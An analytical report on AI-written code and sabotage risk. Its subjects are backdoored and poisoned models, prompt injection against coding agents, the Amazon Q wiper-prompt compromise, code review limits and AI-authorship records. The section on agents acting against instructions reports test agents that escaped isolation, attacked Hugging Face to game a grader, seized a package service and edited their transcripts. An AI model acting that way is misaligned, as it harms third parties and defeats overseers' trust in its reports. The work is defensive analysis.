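Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor, because the tester would have to hit on the cue by chance. Researchers have therefore looked for signs inside the model. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that a simple classifier, reading the internal activity of the models from *Sleeper Agents*, could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. This was encouraging, but the researchers had made these backdoors themselves, and it isn't clear that one planted by someone else would leave such an obvious sign.

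Microsoft researchers went further in February 2026 with *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that works without knowing the cue or the hidden behavior in advance. Poisoned models tend to memorize some of the poisoned examples, so an examiner can get them to repeat fragments, and their internal activity looks unusual when the cue is present. The scanner uses these signs to reconstruct likely cues and then tests them. It recovered working cues from deliberately poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

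The method works best when the backdoor always produces the same response. Insecure code can take many forms, so a backdoor that inserts it is probably one of the harder kinds to detect. A clean result would not prove that the model is safe. The scanner also needs the model's files. A power company that downloads an open model could scan it, but one that pays for access to a closed model over the internet would depend on the developer to scan it.

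Defenders have an advantage because, as Anthropic points out, the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model with methods the attacker could not anticipate. This works only if developers keep the training data and old versions of the model. An operator can also look for vulnerable code regardless of where it came from, but the work of Yan and colleagues suggests that a single scanner is not enough.

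### The DeepSeek-R1 findings

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported behavior that looked a little like a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its tests, the model wrote vulnerable code more often when a request mentioned certain subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers politically sensitive, even though these had no bearing on the programming. The rate was 19 percent when the request contained nothing unusual and 27.2 percent when it was for an industrial control system in a politically sensitive region.

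CrowdStrike's figure of up to 50 percent is a relative increase, not the share of code that was vulnerable. In the control system example, the vulnerable share rose by 8.2 percentage points, making it about 43 percent higher than normal.

CrowdStrike offered an innocent explanation for this behavior and did not accuse DeepSeek of planting it. Chinese rules require AI models to uphold official political values, and training a model to react negatively to certain subjects could worsen its work on any task that mentions them. Such side effects are plausible, since Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. CrowdStrike also found that R1 refused 45 percent of requests on behalf of a banned religious movement, even when it had already planned a full answer. Its researchers ran the model without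 DeepSeek's outer filters, so the political training evidently affects how the model itself handles programming tasks. Another possible explanation is that R1 had seen fewer good examples of software written for such users.

The innocent explanations seem more likely. A saboteur would want a particular flaw to appear reliably so that they could exploit it later. A moderate rise in assorted flaws would be much less useful to them, and tests like CrowdStrike's can detect it. An operator choosing a model, or a government deciding whether to ban one, may reasonably object to the behavior whatever its cause. But calling it sabotage requires evidence of intent, and none is public.

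### Misled models and hijacked tools

An attacker can also make a sound model produce bad results. Coding agents read bug reports, web pages, documentation and other people's code while they work, and they cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions. Anyone who can write in a place that an agent reads could try to exploit this by planting instructions for the model, which security researchers call prompt injection.

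Nong and colleagues cite measurements in which a malicious suggestion in the problem description raised the vulnerable share of agents' working patches from at most 6.0 percent to 40.7 percent. They also cite a study of tools that look up reference material before writing code, in which one poisoned sample compromised roughly half of the code the tools then wrote. These attacks require no access to the training data or the model, but the agent must read the malicious material at the right time. Anyone who keeps that material can examine it afterwards.

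Researchers have demonstrated similar weaknesses in commercial tools. According to Sandelin, the security company Trail of Bits showed in August 2025 that an ordinary-looking bug report could lead a coding assistant to install a backdoor while the developer saw nothing unusual. That October, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, acknowledged prompt injection problems in two of its coding tools in a security bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). Some commands could run without a person's confirmation if the user had a session open and the tool read a malicious file.

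An attacker can tamper with a coding tool just as with any other program. This happened to Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, in July 2025. According to a bulletin from AWS (2025), the attacker used an access token to put malicious code into the public repository of the tool's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Amazon's release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0 of the extension.

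The addition contained instructions for the assistant to wipe users' systems and delete their cloud resources. AWS found that the code shipped with the official product but changed nothing in customers' systems because a syntax error kept it from running. Amazon revoked the stolen credentials, removed the code and released a clean version. According to Sandelin, the bad version had been available for two days.

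SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the bad version was released on July 17, four days after the pull request that a person claiming responsibility said started the attack. This person also boasted of receiving administrator credentials "on a silver platter". Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but the number who received the bad version may be much smaller.

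Examining Amazon's model could not have caught this, because nobody had altered the model. The attacker wanted destruction rather than flawed code, and there is no public sign that Amazon Q wrote vulnerable programs as a result. But someone who can change a tool's instructions could just as easily ask for weaker code, and users would take much longer to notice a missing safety check than deleted files.

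A hijacked tool is easier to deal with than a poisoned model in one respect. The bad release, like a flawed library, had a version number that customers could check. A record of the code such a tool writes would have to include the tool and its exact version as well as the model, since several tools can run the same model. Sandelin notes that Claude Code receives several updates a week, so the product's name alone would not narrow the search by much.

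### Agents that act against their instructions

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. No person had told them to. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. Each agent had a program to break into and a hidden piece of data to retrieve as proof. OpenAI reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and intended to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

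Some of the tasks were apparently impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from this group. The agents communicated and reached the internet through a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software packages.

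Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. OpenAI's customers and products were not affected.

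The agents attacked Hugging Face to pass their test. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the automatic grader to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. In fact, OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how they had obtained the answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal solutions, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Some of the agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

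Nobody has reported that these agents planted flaws in software for others to use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with its public models or datasets, and the company found its software supply chain clean. Many organizations download models from the site, and an altered model could have harmed every organization that downloaded it. The agents had also gained administrator control of OpenAI's package service in late June. Companies use the same kind of service to supply dependencies to their builds, so an agent with such control could in principle change what goes into a finished product.

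OpenAI found an episode in its training records that is closer to ordinary programming. An agent tasked with recreating a software package broke through the interface meant for testing its work, copied the original package into its submission and received a high score. A customer would have received working code that looked newly written by a model but was really somebody else's. Nong and colleagues cite a broader finding that one in five agent runs contained an insecure action with no attacker involved. An agent can act insecurely without disobeying, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents break their instructions.

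The agents' attempts to falsify their own records matter most for provenance. They looked for ways to edit or delete their transcripts because they believed the grader would read them. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places, though only on a small scale. A log that a coding agent can change is therefore weak evidence of what the agent did. The program that runs the agent, or a separate system, should write the log and store it where the agent cannot reach it.

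It also took OpenAI some time to understand what was happening. One internal team noticed the agents' messages and internet use in late May. In late June an alert led staff to the message board, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of activity that began on July 8. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face published its own account. OpenAI has since promised stricter isolation, less internet access and more computing power for monitoring the agents' reasoning.

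All of this happened in an unusual setting. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype whose task was to attack software. It lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's commercial products, and the company believes those safeguards would have identified the behavior as unsafe. METR's investigators had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A coding agent at a defense contractor would have a more routine task and more supervision. But it might well face a test it cannot pass, and it could respond by weakening the test or removing a safety check. This could resemble sabotage even though the agent was not trying to make the system fail.

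### How a human saboteur compares

People sabotaged software long before models could write it, so a poisoned model should be compared with a malicious employee or contributor. Sandelin argues that the model is a different category of threat because of its scale and speed. The XZ Utils attacker spent more than two years gaining access to a single library, whereas a compromised model could add vulnerabilities to every project whose developers use it. Most coding tools run on only three or four families of models.

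The potential reach is real, but it also makes the attack harder to hide. A backdoor that acts in thousands of projects gives thousands of people a chance to find it, and one discovery could expose all the rest. An attacker can reduce this risk by choosing a rare cue, as Schuster and colleagues did when they singled out one project, but the attack then loses most of its scale. A human saboteur can also reach many systems through one popular library, and can adjust to how colleagues react.

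The effort these attacks take is harder to compare than Sandelin suggests. An attacker can easily write 250 documents but must also get them into the training data, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. The backdoor must then survive the rest of the training, the target must use that model, a developer must accept the bad code, and the attacker must find out where it ended up. Somebody inside a contractor's team can skip most of these steps. A state that wants to damage one particular substation controller may still find it more dependable to bribe or place an employee. Poisoning suits a patient attacker who doesn't much mind who the victims are. Misleading an agent with planted text is probably easier than either, because the attacker can try again the next day.

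When investigators suspect a person, they can look for a motive in debts, loyalties or suspicious contacts. A person with a motive is also responsible for a poisoned model or a hijacked tool, but may never have had any contact with the victim, so a security check on the contractor's staff would find nothing. In the case of the OpenAI agents, there was no such person to find. Background checks and the threat of prison don't deter an agent that is trying to pass a test, but the agents' written reasoning gave investigators more direct evidence of motive than they usually get from a human suspect.

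Schuster and colleagues explain why a person's work is easier to trace than changes to a model. Professional teams normally attribute every line of production code to a developer's commit, and other developers review it. A model's weights change continually during training, and source control systems typically do not track those changes. Planted flaws can also pass for honest mistakes. The insecure settings in the experiment were ones that programmers already choose by accident, and two of the three real projects in the case studies contained cryptographic errors before the researchers began their work.

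As of December 2026, nobody has publicly traced a backdoor in deployed defense or infrastructure software to a poisoned model. This is only mildly reassuring, because governments and utilities may keep such a discovery secret, and proving it would be difficult even for an investigator who had the vulnerable code. The investigator would have to establish that a model wrote the code, obtain that exact version of the model, show that it produces the flaw under some particular condition, and connect that behavior to material that somebody planted. If the supplier kept no record of the model, the investigator could trace the code only to the name on the commit, which might be forged or might belong to a developer who only accepted a suggestion.

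## What human code review catches and misses

Code review, in which a second person reads a change before it joins the main code, is the usual safeguard against accidental flaws and sabotage. The value of tracking authorship depends partly on how well review works. In experiments, reviewers miss many known security flaws even when looking for them. AI coding tools have also given reviewers much more to read.

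### What a reviewer sees

A reviewer who opens a pull request typically sees a title, a description of its purpose, automated test results, and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. The reviewer can comment on particular lines before approving the change, rejecting it or waiting for a better version. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, list finding defects as one of several goals of code review. Teams also use reviews to improve the code and spread knowledge of it.

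Code review today is much lighter than the code inspections of the 1970s, in which several people with fixed roles met to go through a program. Reviewers now work separately, when they have time, and usually start from the diff.

A diff often doesn't contain enough information to reveal a bug. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 bugs that people had found and fixed, and had an AI model judge whether the diff alone was enough to reveal each one. The diff was enough for 46.1 percent of the bugs in open-source projects, but only 22.8 percent of those in two large repositories belonging to one company. For the rest, a reviewer needed to know the project, look at other files or run the program. Control software may be harder still to review, because whether a change is correct can depend on how quickly a pump or switch responds.

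Many reviewers also don't think of security first. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182 more, and found that most did not immediately mention security as something they focus on. In their study of Chromium OS, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) note that many open-source projects require reviews but keep releasing vulnerable software.

### How many flaws reviewers find

In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of common types. No developer found all seven. On average they found 33 percent, and one in five found none, according to Sandelin. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a high score may partly reflect a willingness to flag anything suspicious.

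These developers knew that they were doing a security review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when reviewers aren't told to focus on security. They asked 150 people, mostly working software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that handled registrations for a web service. The code contained two vulnerabilities. It wrote personal data to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, which attackers have long been able to break. Some participants received no special instructions, while others were told that the researchers were interested in security.

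| Vulnerability | Found without the instruction (33 people) | Found with the instruction (41 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data in the error log | 1 (3%) | 19 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection | 7 (21%) | 25 (61%) |

Sandelin writes that telling reviewers to focus on security "improved detection by a factor of eight", in a passage that reads as if the number came from the experiment with 30 developers. It comes from Braz and colleagues, whose own summary says that the probability of detection rose eightfold. That cannot be right, because the probability of finding the outdated password protection only went from 21 to 61 percent. The eight is a ratio of odds, and odds are the number of times reviewers found a flaw divided by the number of times they missed it. Adding up both vulnerabilities gives:

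- Without the instruction: 8 found and 58 missed, a detection rate of 12.1 percent and odds of 0.138
- With the instruction: 44 found and 38 missed, a detection rate of 53.7 percent and odds of 1.158
- Ratio of the odds: 1.158 ÷ 0.138 = about 8.4
- Ratio of the detection rates: 53.7 ÷ 12.1 = about 4.4

Reviewers with the instruction were therefore a little over four times as likely to find a given vulnerability. If the rate had risen eightfold, they would have found 97 percent.

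A fourfold improvement is remarkable for a one-sentence instruction, but the instructed reviewers still missed nearly half of the vulnerabilities in a short piece of code. A security checklist did not significantly improve their results, even when the researchers cut it to seven relevant items. Seven of those who missed the outdated password protection blamed a lack of knowledge or experience, which an instruction can't supply. The experiment was also a single online exercise, and a developer who sees the same reminder on every pull request may soon stop noticing it.

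The uninstructed reviewers' answers explain some of their misses. Several had concentrated on the code's structure or readability, and three said that finding such a flaw was not their job. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." That assumption is reasonable in a large organization, but dangerous if the assessors assume that the reviewer has already looked.

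### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most if the two people miss different flaws. Suppose that each reviewer misses 67 percent of flaws, as the developers in the 2013 experiment did on average. If one person's misses have nothing to do with the other's, then:

- Both miss a flaw: 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.449
- At least one finds it: 1 − 0.449 = 0.551, or about 55 percent

A third reviewer would raise this to 70 percent.

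Real reviewers do worse, because some flaws are hard for almost everyone. Suppose that half of the flaws are easy and each reviewer misses 40 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 94 percent. The average is still 67 percent, but the result for two reviewers changes:

- Both miss an easy flaw: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.160
- Both miss a hard flaw: 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.884
- Both miss a flaw, on average: (0.160 + 0.884) ÷ 2 = 0.522
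- At least one finds it: about 48 percent

The chance that two equally good reviewers both miss a flaw is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate from one flaw to another. If every reviewer finds the same third of the flaws, a second reviewer adds nothing. Two specialists who look for completely different things could find 66 percent together. An organization adding a second reviewer should therefore choose someone with a different background from the first, rather than whoever is free next.

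Telling one reviewer what to look for can help more than adding a second reviewer who hasn't been told. At the rates Braz and colleagues measured, two uninstructed reviewers would have a 6 percent chance of finding the personal data in the log and a 38 percent chance of finding the outdated password protection, even if their misses were independent. One instructed reviewer had a 46 percent chance of finding the first and a 61 percent chance of finding the second.

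### The XZ Utils backdoor

These experiments concern flaws that nobody was trying to get past a reviewer. The XZ Utils attacker, by contrast, did years of legitimate work to earn the project's trust before planting the backdoor.

Reviewers did not stop the XZ Utils backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024 while measuring a database's speed. According to Sandelin, Freund noticed that Secure Shell connections, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, were taking half a second longer than expected. He traced the delay to XZ Utils. The vulnerability received the highest possible severity score.

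The years of honest work mattered because reviewers don't read everyone's code equally closely. The developers Newman and colleagues interviewed decide how carefully to read code partly by the contributor's seniority, expertise and past work. This saves time when colleagues are honest, but a saboteur can exploit it by first building a record of good work. Correctly labeling the code as human-written would not have warned anybody, although a record of authorship helps maintainers find the same contributor's other work after the sabotage is discovered.

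The XZ Utils backdoor is the best-known human baseline for sabotage that gets through review, but one case can't give a success rate. Nobody can count undiscovered backdoors, and attempts that reviewers reject attract less attention. The backdoor's discovery supports Sandelin's advice to monitor software in operation as well as review it beforehand. But the discovery also depended on Freund being able to investigate, whereas an engineer at a power company might notice a similar delay in a substation controller and have no access to the vendor's source code.

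### More code for each reviewer

The best evidence on how AI changes reviewers' workload comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had about doubled.

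The company coped mainly by letting AI tools do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before the rise (%) | After the rise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89 | 68 |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19 | 84 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 21 |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50 | about 50 |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while roughly doubling the number they approved without comment. Someone who approves silently may have read every line, but it seems unlikely that all of the extra approvals got the same attention. A silent approval could still satisfy a rule that a person must sign off on AI-written code, so the value of the Pentagon's human approval rule depends partly on how much time its reviewers have.

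Many agent-written changes in public projects have no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. Of these pull requests, 61 percent had no recorded review activity. Agents also wrote 72 percent of the review comments. Maintainers may have looked at some of the changes with no recorded review, but an outsider can't tell which ones.

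When people do review AI-written code, there is little evidence that they approve it carelessly. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labeled as AI-written with others by the same developers, adjusting for size. The labeled ones received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code had 11.8 percent more rounds of human review, although He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds. Reviewers also seem to give security some extra attention. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that agents' security-related pull requests took longer to review than their other pull requests and received more than twice as many comments. The main danger is probably that reviewers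 run out of time before they have reviewed everything.

### What merges and reverts can show

Merge rates vary too much between settings to measure quality. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the overall merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, and AI-labeled pull requests merged about as often as others. Popular public projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, according to work summarized in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* reports that people merged 86.6 percent of security-related changes by OpenAI's Codex, but only about half of those by the agents Copilot and Devin.

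Some of this variation is unrelated to the code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributes most rejections of agents' pull requests to circumstances such as another developer having already made the change or the pull request being too large. It also found that people merged most pull requests without revisions, whether they came from humans or agents. When people do revise an agent's pull request, the merge partly reflects those people's work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from 717 pull requests inspected by hand that whether a pull request was merged or rejected is not enough on its own to judge an agent.

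A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. At He's company, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, though that share should have risen if weaker review were letting many more bad changes through. At April 2026 usage levels, the estimated number of reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-labeled change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

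This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues argue, but very weak evidence about security. Somebody has to notice a problem before reverting the change that caused it. People notice a broken button within hours, but a missing access check causes no trouble until an attacker finds it, perhaps years later, and much of the company's AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended. Even when maintainers find such a flaw, they may repair it with a new change instead of reverting the old one. And as fewer people read the code, they notice fewer flaws, which could keep the revert rate low even if the flaws are still there.

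In the study, AI-labeled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, which means that developers seldom used AI to write reverts. The figure does not measure how often AI-written code was later reverted.

Security problems could grow quickly without affecting these figures. Sandelin cites a 2025 analysis of a Fortune 50 company whose AI-assisted teams worked four times as fast and shipped code with ten times as many security findings. A finding is not necessarily an exploitable flaw, but the comparison shows why an organization should track security findings separately from reverts.

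### Deference and missing explanations

People who supervise automated systems tend to accept their output too readily, especially under time pressure, a tendency known as automation bias. Sandelin cites a review of 74 studies that found it in aviation, healthcare, military operations and nuclear safety. Sandelin suggests that this bias leads programmers to check whether code looks wrong rather than whether it is correct, and AI-written code usually looks fine.

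*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for reviews done with AI. In the study, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. Some started from a ChatGPT review, which had found 42 percent of the problems on average. These developers' final reviews contained a median of 50 percent, the same as for developers who worked without AI. They mostly stayed near the lines ChatGPT had pointed out instead of adding their own discoveries, and they didn't save any time.

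Most of the planted problems concerned general quality rather than security, and ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4, a much weaker model than current ones. A better AI review would have raised the developers' scores but might not have made them search more widely, and the remaining flaws would be the ones AI is bad at finding. Tufano's team recommends that people review the code before looking at the AI's comments.

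A reviewer who is unsure about a piece of code can normally ask its author why it is there, but an author who accepted a model's suggestion without understanding it may not be able to answer. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who answered a question about this, 24 percent said that at least half the time, an author could not explain or justify a change. Almost half said this happened more often than before AI, while about a quarter said it happened less. One interviewee described the typical reply as "AI just did this and I left it like that."

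The author's reputation also becomes a poor guide. A reviewer may know that a colleague writes careful code, but not whether the colleague wrote this code or even read it. One developer told Newman's team that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. The XZ Utils attacker exploited reviewers' habit of relying on reputation, so losing that habit would be an improvement if reviewers had time for the extra scrutiny. But 35 percent of the respondents said their reviews were less thorough than they wanted at least half the time.

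A record of AI authorship would be at best a modest help during review. Some reviewers would use one. One interviewee said that with human code they check the logic of every condition, and another said that with AI-written code they also ask whether the change should exist at all. Others found such labels unhelpful, or doubted that anyone could say how much of a mixed change was AI-written. Among developers who ranked the available remedies, only 10 percent put information about how the code was made, or how well the author understood it, among their two most helpful, compared with 27 percent for having authors check their own work first.

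### AI reviewers, testing and proof

Some companies have concluded that people should stop reviewing code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction from StrongDM, which uses agents to develop software, that humans must not review the code. But guidelines from the major Linux distribution Debian and the security organization OWASP require human review of every pull request.

AI reviewers have become good enough to make this a serious disagreement. Yang and colleagues tested them on past changes that had introduced a known bug, and counted a success when an agent named the bug among its five most important findings. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 percent of the bugs in the open-source projects, for about $3 per review. The older Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7 percent.

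The experiment also shows that bugs that are hard for people to find tend to be hard for AI too. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half, so their score was 50 percent by design. The agent found 79.6 percent of the bugs they had caught, but only 64.2 percent of those they had missed. Together they would have caught 82.1 percent, compared with 86 percent if their misses were independent, so the agent was still a useful second reviewer. The test excludes bugs that nobody has found yet, which may be harder for both.

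Performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent on the company's private code, partly because so few of its bugs were visible in the diff. Defense and infrastructure suppliers also have large private code bases, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to what they should expect. The agents also sometimes relied on misleading descriptions and comments. This is a serious weakness against sabotage, because an attacker who submits a change can also write its description.

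The agents that Sun and colleagues tested usually spotted the flaw in code they had just written when asked to review it. Sandelin therefore goes too far in arguing that one model should review another's code because a model cannot catch its own systematic blind spots. Using a different model is still sensible, because it is less likely to share a peculiar mistake or a backdoor. But the two models may not be independent, since both may have learned from the same public documents, including poisoned ones. Most of the disguised flaws that Yan and colleagues tested on GPT-4 and Gemini got past both.

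AI reviewers do not seem to have solved the shortage of time either. Developers who used them generally told Newman and colleagues that their reviews had become better and faster, but they had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This may be because the busiest reviewers are the most likely to use AI.

Automated tests have the advantage of running the code, and they can do so after every change. But they show only that the program behaves correctly in the situations someone thought to test. The security tests that exposed the flaws in Endor Labs' experiments existed only because people had already discovered those flaws. One of Newman's interviewees described an AI-written repair that fixed the intended problem but would have caused another for almost everyone who viewed their mail. The team realized this only after merging the repair. Tests are even weaker when the agent that wrote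 the code also wrote the tests.

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Programmers write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do, and then prove that the code meets it. Another program checks each step of the proof. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C. A proof that a program never reads or writes outside its allotted memory would rule out buffer overflows, accidental or deliberate, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

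But a proof shows only that code meets its specification under certain assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, worked correctly. In the code that Braz's participants reviewed, a proof that new users are registered correctly would not have revealed that the error log contained personal data, unless the specification prohibited it. AI can help write both the code and the proof, but people still have to check that the specification describes what they want, and a saboteur could try to weaken it. Checking the specification is easiest for small components with stable requirements, such as the part of a controller that keeps a switch within safe limits, and much harder for a command-and-control system whose requirements change with every release.

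## Recording AI authorship while the code is written

A coding tool can easily record which lines its model has just written. A few weeks later, after people have edited and merged the code, it may be impossible to tell. Yet most projects rely on the history in Git, the program most developers use to store versions of their code. Git normally names a person as the author of every line, even if a model wrote it.

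### Why the record names a person

When a developer makes a commit, Git saves a snapshot of the files along with a message, the time, and the name and email address in the developer's settings. It doesn't record how the changes since the previous snapshot were made, so a line the developer wrote looks the same as one they copied from a website or accepted from a model.

Developers use the command git blame to find out where a line came from. It works backward through the snapshots to the commit that last changed the line and shows the author's name. Git AI's *Agent Blame*, which describes an open-source extension to Git, says the command is useful because it tells people whom to ask about a piece of code. The name doesn't help if that person never understood the code.

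Some agents commit under an account of their own, and then the history does name them. But Claude Code, for one, rarely does this.

### Labels in the commit message

The simplest way to record AI authorship is to add a line to the commit message. Before coding agents existed, developers used the Co-authored-by line to credit a colleague who had worked on the same change, and some agents now add it with their own name. The line shows that an agent took part in the commit, but not what the agent did.

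*Commit messages for AI-assisted code*, an unofficial draft from the Apache Software Foundation, recommends a Generated-by line instead. It also advises committers to explain what the AI did and what they did themselves, and to add a second label if AI played a significant role. None of this is compulsory for the hundreds of open-source projects the foundation hosts, and they may change the convention.

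The draft's examples show that such labels are hard to keep consistent. One names a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while others name a tool, such as Cursor, which can run several models. Somebody looking for code from one faulty model would learn little from "Cursor". In the example where a person heavily edits Copilot's code, the message mentions Copilot in an ordinary sentence but has no Generated-by line, so a search for the label would miss it.

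The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has tested such a label on a much larger scale. Kernel developer Sasha Levin pushed for written rules on AI at a maintainers' meeting in late 2025, and the rules came with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). They required contributors to add an Assisted-by line naming the agent, the model version, and any specialized analysis tools.

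In August 2026, the Linux kernel's change log recorded a new rule that removed the model's name from the label, leaving only "LLM", for large language model. In October, Levin proposed dropping the label altogether. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), this was because only about 10 percent of 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors did not know about the rule and others ignored it. By early November, the label was gone from *AI Coding Assistants*, the kernel document that had introduced it.

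There is some support for the belief that most AI use went unlabeled. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the kernel's networking code, estimated in August that between a third and a half of the patches for its next release seemed to be minor AI-driven fixes and cleanups. This was a quick impression of one part of the kernel, but it is well above 10 percent. Suppose that AI helped with 40 of every 100 commits and 10 carried the label:

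- AI-assisted commits without a label: 40 − 10 = 30
- All commits without a label: 100 − 10 = 90
- AI-assisted share of the unlabeled commits: 30 ÷ 90 = 33 percent

A search for the label would then find only a quarter of the AI-assisted commits, and a missing label would be poor evidence that a person had worked without AI.

Kernel maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. They agreed that this information could go into the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, according to a report by the Linux news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Reviewers will see it there, but the email does not normally become part of the commit. An investigator could find the email years later in the mailing list's public archive, but doing this for thousands of commits would be slow.

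Software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis proposes a much fuller label in *Documenting AI-generated code commits*. The label has separate headers for the tool, the model, a summary of the task, each prompt, the number of tokens, and the AI's role, such as writing code or fixing a bug. Developers can also include the model's replies and reasoning, though Spinellis expects they will often omit them. The paper's example uses nine headers to document increasing the space below a title from 10 to 12 pixels.

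Recording that much detail is practical only if the tool does it automatically, and Spinellis suggests configuring bots to do so. A defense contractor would need to keep secrets out of the prompts, since everyone with access to the repository could read the prompts. Even a label this detailed applies to a whole commit, which may contain both a model's code and a person's.

### Records for individual lines

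In January 2026, Cursor, the company behind the coding tool of that name, published *Agent Trace*, an open format for recording which lines came from a model. Any toolmaker can use it. A record can contain the following:

| Part of the record | Contents | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Version, ID and time | The version of the format, a unique identifier, and when the tool made the record | Yes |
| Files and lines | The path of each file and the first and last line of each passage | Yes |
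| Contributor | Human, AI, mixed or unknown, with the model's name and version if there is one | No |
| Revision | The commit that the line numbers refer to | No |
| Tool | The coding tool's name and version | No |
| Conversation | A link to the exchange that produced the code | No |
| Content hash | A short fingerprint calculated from the text of the passage | No |
| Metadata | Anything else the toolmaker wants to add | No |

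A record with every optional part filled in would be enough to find the surviving code from a particular model and version. But the format requires so little that a valid record could list lines 1 to 50 of a file without naming the model or even indicating that AI was involved. If the record also omits the revision, the line numbers no longer match the code once somebody adds a line above it. An organization that wants to rely on the format would have to set its own stricter rules.

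The specification deliberately leaves open where to store the records. They could be in local files, a database, or Git notes, which are comments that Git attaches to a commit without changing it. Cursor also excludes legal ownership, the model's training data, and code quality from the format, and does not require any particular interface.

In late November 2026, Agent Trace was still at version 0.1.0 and a request for comments. Its formal rules still accepted only two-part version numbers, such as 1.0, so its own examples, which use 0.1.0, were invalid. Cursor supplies sample code for using the format with Cursor or Claude Code. There appears to be no published count of the projects that have adopted the format, so it is better treated as a proposal than as a working standard.

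Git AI is a finished Git extension that does a similar job. It works with 12 coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor. As an agent works, it reports each passage it generates. When the developer commits, Git AI condenses these reports into a log and attaches it to the commit as a Git note. A variant of git blame displays the model, agent and prompt behind each line.

Git AI's developers also say the tool's logs survive squashes and other operations that rewrite a project's history. That would solve a serious problem, but no independent test of the claim seems to be public.

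### Following one change through the records

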